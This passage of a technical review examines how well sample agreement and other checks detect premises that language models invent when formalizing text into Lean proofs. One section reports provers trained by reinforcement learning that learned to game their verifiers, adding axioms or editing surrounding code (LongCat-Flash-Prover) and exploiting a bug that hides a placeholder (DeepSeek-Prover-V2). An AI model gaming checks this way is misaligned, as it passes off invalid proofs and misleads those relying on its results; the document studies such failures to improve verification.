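All three failures were formulas too weak to enforce. An invented premise is the opposite error, since it makes a proof's assumptions too strong. The 25% for majority voting therefore doesn't measure how often a vote would keep an invented premise.

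The search for formulas that are safe to rely on is better suited to detecting invented premises. Suppose one sample of the cat problem contains the two given premises and another adds the rule that nice things are red. The model then has to decide whether the text guarantees that rule. If it correctly answers no, the search stops at the faithful file, however many samples contain the rule. Sampling supplies the candidates, but the decision comes from comparing them with the text, so a good result for this method wouldn't be evidence that agreement detects inventions.

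### Agreement between the steps of a proof

Liu and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, claim that agreement improves theorem proving. Their basic score, the share of sampled solutions that contain a given statement, is close to the support score. They recognize different wordings of a statement by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. However, statements with similar meanings don't always entail each other. For example, "nice things are red" and "red things are nice" would probably have similar embeddings, but neither implies the other.

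They also compare which steps depend on which others, and how similar the overall structure of the solutions is. For theorem proving, they then add something that isn't agreement at all:

score = β × agreement + (1 − β) × soundness

The soundness term checks whether each step follows from its premises, and β sets the balance between soundness and agreement. Liu and Fang don't report the value of β or what share of proofs were valid when agreement was used alone, so the soundness check may account for much of the improvement. Like Lean's kernel, the soundness check would accept a step that follows from an invented premise.

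The size of the improvement is also unclear. Liu and Fang say that their method raises the share of valid proofs by 8.3% over a single sample. Their table gives these figures:

| Method | Valid proofs |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 62.4% |
| Majority vote | 67.8% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 70.2% |
| Search over several lines of reasoning | 72.6% |
| External tools | 74.9% |
| Their method | 79.1% |

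The rise over a single sample is 16.7 percentage points, or 27% in relative terms. The other rows also don't show a gain of 8.3 by either measure. The algebra results have the same problem, since the claimed gain is 9.6% but the table shows a rise from 65.7% to 81.2%.

One of their calculations is wrong as well. They give a formula for the number of samples k that makes a majority vote reliable, where τ is the model's error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result:

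k ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2τ)²

Liu and Fang say that, with an error rate of 30%, 12 samples are enough to limit the chance that correct answers fail to form a majority to 1%, but the formula gives 58. With 12 independent samples, that chance is about 12%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they acknowledge that their method may miss an error that many samples share.

A proof assistant probably didn't check any of these proofs. Liu and Fang don't name the theorems or say how they decided which proofs were valid. They mention Isabelle/HOL only as one of the external tools in a competing method, and they list integration with formal verification systems as future work. They report that missing conditions fell by 42.1% in a review of 100 proofs. But a missing condition is one that the proof needs and doesn't state, so this result doesn't show whether the method removes conditions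 the model invented.

Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025), in *SelfCheckAgent*, ran a clearer test on mathematical prose. They had GPT-4o write five solutions to each of 998 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and labelled one solution per problem with the help of GPT-3.5 and human reviewers. They then tested whether several methods, including the support question from *SelfCheckGPT*, could detect the wrong solutions by comparing them with other samples.

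The main result is a score of 94.9 for detecting wrong solutions, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Random flagging would already score about 86, because 861 of the 998 solutions contained an error. The original support question, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, scored slightly higher at 95.7.

Detecting the correct solutions was much harder. Random choice would score about 14, GPT-4o as the judge scored 30.6, and the best result was 57.6, again with GPT-3.5. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the labels was 0.31, compared with 0.76 when it judged biographies. One likely reason is that samples can confirm the separate facts in a biography one by one, whereas two correct solutions to a competition problem may share few steps.

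Muhammed and colleagues labelled solutions mainly by their final answers. A solution that reached the wrong number counted as seriously wrong even if all its premises were legitimate. A solution that relied on an invented lemma but reached the right number would count as an error only if a reviewer noticed the lemma in the explanation.

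## Invented premises that every sample repeats

In the cat example, only one of five further samples contained the invented rule that nice things are red, so the rule scored 0.2 and the detector flagged it. If all five samples had contained it, it would have scored 1.0, the same as the genuine premise that the cat is blue.

Suppose a model includes a certain invented premise in a share q of its samples for one problem. Each sample is a separate random draw, so the chance that all k further samples include the premise is q multiplied by itself k times, or q^k:

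| q | Chance that all of 5 samples repeat it | Chance that all of 20 do | Samples needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | less than 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 149 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

These figures apply to the most sensitive detector possible, which flags a premise if even one sample fails to support it. Such a detector would be hard to use because models sometimes leave out genuine premises too. If an invented premise and a genuine one each appear in 98% of samples, a detector that draws 149 samples has a 95% chance of flagging each of them.

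A threshold of 0.5 avoids most of those false alarms, but with that threshold, extra samples make the detector more likely to miss any invented premise that appears more than half the time. A premise with q = 0.6 gets past the detector 68% of the time with five samples and 87% of the time with 20, because the score tends to get closer to 0.6, which is above the threshold, as the number of samples grows.

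Bayes' theorem shows that a cleverer threshold can't fix this. Let g be the share of samples that contain a typical genuine premise, and suppose that m of the k samples contain the premise in question. The odds that it is an invention change as follows:

odds after sampling = odds before × [q^m (1 − q)^(k − m)] / [g^m (1 − g)^(k − m)]

Take g = 0.98 and suppose all five samples agree. If inventions have q = 0.4, the odds of an invention fall by a factor of about 88, so agreement is strong evidence that the premise is genuine. If inventions have q = 0.9, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. If q equals g, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, whatever the samples contain.

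The value of q also depends on temperature. Suppose a premise depends on a single choice between two continuations, to which the model gives probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1.0. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which turns 90% into 98.8%. The chance that 15 samples all make the same choice rises from 21% to 83%. Sampling at a low temperature therefore creates some of the agreement that the detector measures.

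### Errors that survive fifteen samples

The formula doesn't show how common values of q near 1 are in practice. The best evidence comes from factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if at least one differed. They compared meanings the way Kuhn and colleagues did.

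They counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science). These are the counts for TriviaQA, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
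| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but more self-consistent errors than the smallest model in each family. The increase isn't steady, since the 70B Llama model made about a fifth fewer self-consistent errors than the 8B one. The smallest models probably have few self-consistent errors because they rarely give the same answer to anything 16 times in a row. The last column, the share of errors with no disagreement between samples, matters most for a detector, and in the largest models it was close to a third.

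Tan and colleagues also varied the number of samples. The number of errors that still counted as self-consistent dropped steeply at first, then levelled off after about ten samples. If every error had the same q below 1, each new sample would shrink the count by the same factor. The levelling suggests that some errors have a moderate q and soon show a disagreement, while others have a q so close to 1 that five more samples make little difference. Fifteen samples can't show whether q is exactly 1, because an error with q = 0.99 would still count as self-consistent 86% of the time.

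They then tested several detectors on four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-12B. For each model and dataset, they built one set of self-consistent errors and one of inconsistent errors, equal in size and paired with the same number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
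|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's text | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance follows in part from the definition of self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because their samples didn't disagree, so each should have an entropy of about zero. An error with zero entropy can tie with a correct answer, which counts as half in the AUROC, but it can't have higher entropy than one. If 80% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.8 / 2 = 0.40, and it could never exceed 0.50. The highest measured value, 0.54, is slightly over this limit, probably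 because the method also uses the model's answer probabilities and so doesn't return exactly zero.

The counts and the other rows of the table are therefore more informative than the entropy scores. A probe is a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers inside the model as it processes the answer. The probe also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though the definition of these errors doesn't guarantee that it will fail. When a model repeats an error every time, its internal states apparently look more like those that go with a correct answer.

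### A second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues got better results by adding a different model as a verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe examines the verifier's internal states. The final score mixes the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × (probe on the first model) + λ × (probe on the verifier)

They chose λ on held-out questions, but setting it to 0.5 also worked well. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model and Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, the AUROC for self-consistent errors on TriviaQA rose from 0.87 to 0.95. Larger verifiers helped more than small ones. Verifiers from a different model family than the first model also helped more than verifiers of similar size from the same family.

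This assumes that different models repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues checked how many of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a second model. The overlap ranged from 5.4%, with Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA, to 28.7%, with Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ. These figures probably understate how many errors the models share, because an error didn't count as shared if the second model gave the same wrong answer in only 14 of its 15 samples. A person who asked that model once would still almost certainly get the wrong answer.

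The probes need labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and they transfer imperfectly to new datasets. When Tan and colleagues trained a single-model probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.69 to 0.79. Adding the verifier raised this to between 0.79 and 0.88. A probe for invented premises would presumably need labelled examples of genuine and invented premises, and no collection of useful size seems to exist. The method also requires access to internal states, which companies don't provide for their closed models. An open verifier could still read a closed model's files, but only the verifier's half of the score would be available.

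A figure such as "a third of all errors" shouldn't be applied to formal proofs, because none of these questions involved proofs. A trivia answer comes from the model's memory, whereas the text a model formalizes is in the prompt, which might make repeated inventions rarer. Sixteen short answers can easily agree, but 16 complete Lean files almost never will, so the definition works for proofs only if applied to single premises. The Qwen and Llama models in the study date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same count for current models or for premises.

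### What could make a premise recur

Tan and colleagues looked for possible causes in individual cases. When asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals, a model kept answering aluminium instead of magnesium, a mistake that also appears on many blogs. Another repeated error was confusing the full moon with the new moon. They note that confirming such causes would require access to the training data.

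A widespread belief could get into a formalization in the same way, because every sample would use the same common sense to fill a gap in the text. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, added common knowledge was the most frequent fault among the unfaithful wrong answers from single-pass generation. This is good evidence that models add such premises to Lean files, but it is still conjecture that they add the same one each time. A charitable reader might also accept such a premise, like the bridging rule for the Tokyo medals, so a repeated one may not count as an invention.

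Kim and colleagues list some problems on which a model was unfaithful in every run. They asked each model to prove a conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false, three times each. After they set aside faulty problems, both attempts succeeded at least once in 32 combinations of problem, model and prompt. In one of these, GPT-5 gave three unfaithful proofs of a conclusion that the problem's text leaves open. In another, DeepSeek-R1 proved the right answer all three times from an unfaithful formalization. In both cases, every run used the prompt with an added note that a literal translation might not be enough. Without that note, DeepSeek-R1 was still unfaithful in two of three runs on the same problem.

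These cases show that unfaithfulness can recur in Lean proofs, but not whether the same premise recurred, because the list classifies each proof without giving its axioms. The 32 combinations are also a selection of unusual problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often unfaithfulness recurs.

An ambiguous problem gives a clearer case of repetition. It asks, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises establish that the weather was sunny and imply that Alex didn't get sunburnt. The answer is trivially yes if the question means "if Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?", but no, which is the dataset's label, if it means "did Alex get sunburnt, and was it sunny?" GPT-5 proved the "if" version in all six runs where the prompt asked it to prove the statement true. Comparing these six files would show complete agreement on a reading that the dataset treats as wrong.

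Even here the cause is uncertain. The samples may repeat the "if" version because it is the more natural reading, or because it is the only one of the two that GPT-5 could prove as instructed. They also repeat a conclusion rather than an extra premise. Samples would plausibly repeat one reading of an ambiguous premise in the same way, particularly since DeepSeek-V3 chose the unintended reading in 90% of its programs in Jia and colleagues' example about swapping letters.

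The worked examples in a prompt could also lead every sample to invent the same premise, because every sample sees them. Kim and colleagues put the cat problem or something like it into all their prompts. They argue that the examples influence syntax, such as the names of types, but not logic. They report that without examples DeepSeek-R1 ran out of time on 15% of 100 problems, but they don't report whether its axioms changed. Nobody seems to have shown that a rule can carry over from a worked example into the premises of a different problem.

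The most regular repetition in Kim and colleagues' data came from faults in the source text. Before they removed the faulty problems, 60 combinations had proofs in both directions. Of the 28 combinations they removed, 21 had succeeded in both directions in all three runs, compared with 2 of the 32 that remained. Most of the faulty problems had contradictory premises, and a faithful translation reproduces the contradiction every time.

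A false statement in the source can also appear in every sample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem in ProverBench that gives the solutions of the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped. If a model has to use this formula as a premise and translates it correctly, every sample will contain the same false premise. A support score of 1.0 is then correct, because the premise comes from the text, but it is not evidence that the premise is true.

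### Repetition caused by discarding failed runs

Filtering the samples can also create the repetition. Suppose a model tries to prove that the cat is red and adds the rule about nice things in only 10% of its runs. In the other 90% it translates the text faithfully and fails to find a proof. If a program keeps only the files that contain a finished proof, every file it keeps contains the rule, so q rises from 0.1 across all runs to 1 in the filtered set.

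Some of Kim and colleagues' cases show the same pattern. They asked GPT-5 to prove that the true conclusion of one FOLIO problem was false. Two runs succeeded, both with unfaithful formalizations, and the third gave no proof. Anyone comparing only the successful proofs would therefore see no faithful formalization. A support score could still flag the two proofs if they relied on different invented premises, but different proofs of the same false conclusion often rely on the same missing rule.

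This cause is easy to remove by keeping the samples whose proofs failed. The support score uses only the premises of the other samples, so a translation is still useful if the model then failed to prove the theorem. Such samples may even be the most useful, because a model that can't finish a proof has had less help from invented premises. Many systems discard them because they are built to find proofs.

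### Provers that learned a loophole

Training can make a model repeat a fault, and the evidence for this comes from formal proofs themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the program that judges success has a loophole, training also makes the faulty attempts that pass through it more likely, which raises q in the formula.

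The clearest example is in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which describes a prover with 560 billion parameters. Around the 80th training step, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The checks at that point required a file to compile and to leave the target theorem's definition unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem, including imports, helper definitions and instances. The model had learned to cheat through these edits. The team lists axioms created by the model among the tricks its stricter check looks for.

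The new check breaks each file down into its grammatical parts and inspects them for such additions. The team went back to step 80, resumed training with the repaired check, and compared the resulting model with the one that had gone on cheating:

| Check | Model trained with the loophole | Model trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 of 1,024 | 715 of 1,024 |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 of 1,024 | 702 of 1,024 |
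| Stricter check also passed | 286 of 1,024 | 499 of 1,024 |

With the loophole, 713 of the 999 apparently successful proofs (71%) failed the stricter check. After the repair, 203 of the retrained model's 702 proofs (29%) still failed it.

The team doesn't report how often the model cheated repeatedly on the same problem, but the totals give a rough lower limit. The model cheated successfully in about 70% of its attempts. If the rate were the same for every problem, all five further samples would also cheat on about 16% of problems. If the rate varies, the figure is higher, because problems with high rates raise the average of q^5, where q is a problem's cheating rate, more than problems with low rates reduce it. Two samples may cheat in different ways, though, and the team's totals don't separate invented axioms from other tricks.

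DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B also learned to exploit a loophole, the `apply?` bug, which hides a placeholder. According to Vamshi and Yang, the model's developers had already reported this behaviour under Lean 4.9.0. The proofs that Vamshi and Yang removed show that the trick recurs across problems, but not how consistently it recurs on any one problem, because a single accepted attempt counts a problem as solved. When plain sampling went from 32 to 128 attempts per problem, the number of problems with such a proof rose from four to eight, so on some of them the trick probably appeared in only a small share of attempts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole in verification that increases their reward.

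These examples can be caught without comparing samples, because a mechanical check of a single file can usually expose a proof that exploits a loophole in the checking program. An axiom audit finds the hidden placeholder, and Meituan's stricter check finds the forbidden additions.

A model judge with a blind spot would be a more serious problem. Meituan's team trains its translator on formal statements that compile and that a model-based filter passes as consistent with the original English. If that filter regularly accepts a certain kind of added hypothesis, training could teach the translator to add it every time, and no exact check would detect it. This is conjecture, since no published measurement seems to address it. But Kim and colleagues' judge did miss DeepSeek-R1's unfaithful premise about the medals, so such blind spots exist.

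### What sampling still catches

Comparing samples can still be worth using even though it misses some inventions. On 73 of the 88 problems where GPT-5 added an axiom, it did so in only some of the runs. In Tan and colleagues' counts, about 70% of the errors were inconsistent even in the largest models, and semantic entropy ranked those well.

How well a detector does overall depends on the mixture. The AUROC for a mixed set of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones:

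| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.63 |

An overall figure, such as the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues report for semantic entropy, can therefore not show that the detector is useless on one group of errors. The figure can also drop when a better model makes fewer errors of both kinds, if inconsistent errors fall by a larger proportion than consistent ones.

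Filtering also raises the share of repeated inventions among those that remain. Suppose a set of files contains 100 invented premises, of which 20 appear in every sample, and the filter removes 80% of the rest. That leaves 36 inventions, and the 20 repeated ones now make up more than half of the total, up from a fifth. Running the same filter again with more samples will remove few of the remaining inventions. Reviewers who check a premise less carefully because it scored 1.0 are more likely to miss repeated inventions, which the score can't detect.

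### More consistent models and more mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, ICML 2026) also raises doubt about whether consistency is a good sign in a model. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced something with a certain property and was later asked whether its output had that property. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. If it picks another option, it has applied the same idea in two different ways. The 12 tests of this kind cover 491 concepts.

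The researchers compared the results with medical errors that physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model reproduced these errors, adjusting for its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. Across 440 pairs of model and concept, the more consistent models reproduced more errors. With consistency measured from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), the log-odds coefficient was 1.116, so a model that scores 0.3 higher on consistency would have about 40% higher odds of reproducing an error.

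The evidence for this is moderate. When Mancoridis and Hitzig accounted for the similarity between results from the same model, the p-value was 0.036, but that calculation tends to give p-values that are too low with as few as ten models. The effect also shrinks considerably without one of the 12 tests, which measures whether a model approves its own correct answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete. The effect may partly reflect a tendency in some models to approve their own work, which would make them look consistent and also let errors through. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

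Their measure also differs from the agreement that a support score uses. A model could add the same invented rule to every file and, when asked, correctly reject it each time. A program that compares samples would rate the model perfectly consistent, but these tests would rate it inconsistent. GPT-5 came close to this on the Tokyo medals, where it proved the conclusion from an invented axiom and then answered "Uncertain".

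For a detector, their comparison within single models is more relevant, because a support score compares premises that all come from one model. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66. Models were not detectably more or less error-prone on the concepts they handled most consistently, though with a standard error of 0.334 the data can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. So the study doesn't undermine the claim that disagreement exposes many inventions, and it is more relevant to the choice of model. A developer might prefer the model with the steadiest output because it produces fewer false alarms, but if the clinical pattern also holds for formal proofs, that model could repeat more inventions across samples, and the detector would miss them.

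## Comparisons that can expose a repeated error

If a model adds the same rule to every sample, drawing more samples only makes the rule look better supported. A useful comparison has to change whatever causes the repetition. One can change the model, the goal of the proof or the wording of the problem, or check the premises against the source text.

### Proving the conclusion and its negation

One test is to ask a model to prove the conclusion and, in a separate run, its negation, writing new premises each time. If both attempts succeed, the two sets of premises contradict each other, because consistent premises can't prove both that the cat is red and that it isn't. At least one set is then unfaithful to the source text, unless the text contradicts itself. A model that invents whatever premises its proof needs will have to invent different ones when asked to prove the negation.

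Kim and colleagues ran this test on 303 problems with two models and two prompts, which makes 1,212 combinations. With three runs in each direction, both directions succeeded at least once on 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and prompt, and on 3 to 11 of the 100 problems from Multi-LogiEval. That is 60 combinations in all, and their case list shows that most had nothing to do with invention:

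| What explains the proof of the wrong answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| A faulty problem in FOLIO | 28 |
| Only a reversed theorem or an ambiguous question | 19 |
| An unfaithful formalization in at least one run | 13 |

The 28 faulty cases include seven for each combination of model and prompt. Seven FOLIO problems have contradictory premises, so the test apparently found all of them every time. In one, anyone with a student job needs money, Hannah has a student job, and if she needs money then she doesn't need it. A reviewer would want to know about this contradiction, even though it comes from the problem itself and the model didn't invent it.

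In 15 of the 19 cases in the middle row, the model wrote its theorem for the wrong one of the two statements, so it proved the same answer twice. A program can prevent this by checking that one theorem is the negation of the other. The remaining four cases depend on how one reads the question, and three of them concern Alex's sunburn. Kim and colleagues count single proofs instead of combinations, and attribute 21 to reversed theorems, 12 to ambiguity and 27 to unfaithful formalizations. Their case list has only 21 unfaithful proofs, perhaps because the total of 27 counts some proofs with two errors twice.

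The small number of real finds isn't reassuring, because the test misses any invented premise that helps prove only a claim or only its negation. The invented rule that nice things are red lets a model prove that the cat is red. The rule doesn't help the same model prove that the cat isn't red, so that attempt fails and the results look normal. The test would expose the rule only if the model invented another one that leads to the opposite conclusion. The test also misses DeepSeek-R1's reading of the Tokyo medals, which supports the claim that the United States won and offers nothing against it.

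This gap matters most for conclusions the text leaves open. With the two prompts that named an answer, Kim and colleagues' judge found 17 unfaithful formalizations behind proofs of conclusions that FOLIO labels uncertain. After they removed the faulty problems, only one uncertain conclusion had proofs in both directions, so the test probably missed most of the 17.

### Rephrasing the text and asking another model

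Some repeated errors depend on the wording of the question. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that kept answering that 3691 isn't prime, but answered yes when asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and 3691.

One method has the model write ten rewordings of a question and discard any that change its meaning. The model answers each remaining rewording, and a further prompt compares each question and its answer with the original pair. The comparison must include the questions because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. A second model can answer the same questions, and its disagreements count toward the score with a chosen weight.

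The largest gains in the paper are hard to interpret. On questions about which colleges US senators attended, AUROC rose from 0.56 with repeated sampling to more than 0.99 with rewording. On questions about prime numbers, it rose from 0.66 to 0.99. However, every question within a set had the same right answer, and the researchers had written the false answers themselves. Every number in the second set was prime, for example, so a model that tends to say "yes" to reworded questions would score almost perfectly without being able to factor anything. The results on 250 hand-labelled answers from each of two general question sets are more useful:

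| Dataset | Same question repeated | Reworded questions | Reworded questions, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Rewording helped by about seven points on both datasets. The second model, Guanaco-33B, helped further on one and did worse than rewording alone on the other. On the questions about senators, the second models often declined to answer. Rewording alone caught 97% of the false answers there, while Falcon-7B, the smaller of the two second models, caught 21%. A detector should record a refusal as no verdict.

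All of these models are obsolete, but the procedure can be applied to formal proofs by rewording the source text, having the model formalize each version, and testing whether the new premises entail the old ones. The rewording is the weak point because it can introduce the invented premise itself. For example, a model might turn "won the most medals in Tokyo" into "won the most medals at the Tokyo Olympics". The new wording assumes that the medals were won at the Olympics, so every formalization of it would repeat DeepSeek-R1's mistake. Most readers would accept the two versions as the same claim, and if the same model checks whether the rewording kept the meaning, it will probably accept them too.

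A second model can expose a repeated error only if it doesn't make the same error. Large models learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions, common-sense rules and usual readings of ambiguous sentences. In Tan and colleagues' trivia experiments, two models shared well under a third of their repeated errors, but trivia errors often concern obscure facts. Every model is likely to have learned a belief that nearly everyone holds, such as that blue things aren't red.

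In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of logic puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translate every puzzle for a solver without seeing the other's work. A human expert reviews both translations even when the solver's answers match, because both can contain the same misreading. The two models also receive the same instructions and modelling library, which could push them toward the same choice.

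### Testing premises on concrete cases

People often check an equation by trying it on a few numbers. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, apply the same idea to formal translations. One of their puzzles states that Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model first writes this as a formula, with an English comment beside it. It then reads the comment and gives one example that the rule allows (Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions) and one that it forbids (both repair televisions). A solver runs two tests:

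- The formula and the allowed example must be possible together.
- The formula and the forbidden example must be impossible together.

If the model wrote "for some type of machine" where it needed "for every type", both women can still repair televisions and the second test fails. The model can then use the failed example to correct the formula.

The evidence is partly independent because the model does a different, easier task. An example about two people and one machine has no "some" or "every" for the model to confuse. When Raza and Milic-Frayling examined a sample of failed tests, the formula alone was wrong in 53% and the example alone in 10%. Both were wrong in 23%, and the rest were badly formed programs.

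With GPT-4, the answers that passed every test were nearly always right, but many answers didn't pass:

| Dataset | Correct among all answers | Share of answers that passed | Correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicalDeduction | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
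| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling examined the apparent errors in the last column and concluded that the datasets were wrong each time, which would make every figure 100%. They confirmed this for the law school puzzles with the original test answers. But only about 51 answers passed on FOLIO, so even a perfect record there is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6%. The column also measures only whether the final answer was right, and an answer can be right despite an invented premise.

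The method is poorly suited to detecting invented premises, because the examples come from the model's own comment rather than the problem. Suppose the model adds the rule `R2` with the comment "nice things are red". Its examples will then show a nice red cat as allowed and a nice cat of another colour as forbidden. The formula is consistent with both, so the invented rule passes. With GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed all the tests. Two came from programs with constraints that the problem didn't contain, and in another the model had negated "Fiona is quiet" in both the formula and the example.

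The solution is to test cases against the source text. One of the checks in *HyperLogic* temporarily removes a constraint, uses a solver to find situations it had excluded, and compares them with the original puzzle. If the puzzle permits one of those situations, the constraint was too strict. For the cat problem, removing `R2` admits a cat that is blue and nice but not red. Nothing in the text rules out such a cat, so the text doesn't support `R2`, however many samples contain it. Acar and Goldweber use a model to make much the same check at each step of their search between two formulas.

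Suppose the invented rule is that blue things aren't red. Without this rule, a cat could be both blue and red, but a model or a person asked whether this could happen may well say no. It is better to ask which sentence of the text rules it out, because a judge who relies on common sense will then find no sentence to point to.

### Deleting a premise and trying the proof again

A reviewer can also delete a suspect premise without consulting the text and check whether the theorem can still be proved. If it can, the premise is unnecessary, and the reviewer can drop it without deciding whether it was legitimate.

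If the proof fails without a premise, the reviewer learns little more than from a usage report. The proof that the cat is red fails without the invented rule `R2`, but it also fails without the given premise `T1`.

A prover that fails to reach the conclusion after a premise is removed may also have just missed a proof. A solver can show that no proof exists by finding a situation where the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false. That situation is worth keeping to compare with the source text.

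Two invented premises can each make the other look unnecessary. Suppose a file contains both `R2` and another rule, `R3`, that blue things are red. Either rule is enough to prove that the cat is red, so the proof still works if only one is deleted. After finding an unnecessary premise, the reviewer should leave it out while testing the next. Starting with the premises that have the lowest support scores gives the best chance of ending with a proof from well-supported ones.

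If a language model writes the new proof, a program should check that the remaining premises haven't changed. GPT-5 often added an axiom when it couldn't find a proof, even though its prompt told it not to, and it could replace a deleted premise with another invented one.

### Comparing with a translation made by fixed rules

FOL-Proof, the grammar-based checker from Clark and Katz, uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar analyses a sentence, and other software lists the possible scopes of words such as "every" and "some". For example, "Every student saw a teacher" can mean that each student saw a possibly different teacher, or that they all saw the same one. A fixed program turns each reading into a formula, and the checker certifies the model's translation if it is equivalent to at least one of these formulas.

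The system rejects a translation only after it has tried every reading it can handle, and otherwise gives no verdict. The linguists' rules don't come from a language model's training, so a model's tendency to misread a sentence shouldn't affect them.

To measure accuracy, Clark and Katz took correct translations and changed one thing in each, such as reversing an "if–then". The table shows results for ProofWriter and for LongFaithCheck, a set of 2,000 longer sentences that they made themselves:

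| Method | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: altered rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: altered rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One model as judge (Qwen) | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.4% | 61.1% | 99.9% | 26.8% |

The sentences behind the perfect ProofWriter score in the table seem to be ones FOL-Proof could already handle, since it accepted 77.8% of all correct ProofWriter translations and gave no verdict on the rest. The judges were small models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would probably do better. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write an adapter for each benchmark, and tested the adapters' rules partly on benchmark cases. A new kind of text would need a new adapter.

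Abstentions add up quickly when a problem has many sentences. Clark and Katz also tried answering a problem only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question. All the answers were right, but they covered just 25.5% of ProofWriter, 56.7% of PrOntoQA and 70.2% of RuleTaker. These benchmarks use simple, regular English, and they don't include FOLIO, where GPT-5 invented most of its axioms.

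In one of their experiments, they took 500 translations that FOL-Proof had rejected and asked for new ones, with up to three attempts each. Without any feedback, only 4.8% ended in a certified translation, so sampling again rarely fixed the problem, though some of the new failures may have been different mistakes. A short diagnosis of the error raised the rate to 22.8%, and showing the grammar's own formulas raised it to 62.6%.

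FOL-Proof can certify a reading that the grammar allows but nobody would intend. On ordinary model translations, it accepted 10 formulas from LongFaithCheck and 42 from PrOntoQA that differed from the reference. In five of the 10, the model had translated "Some A is not P" as "No A is P". If a model repeated this misreading in every sample, FOL-Proof would approve it every time.

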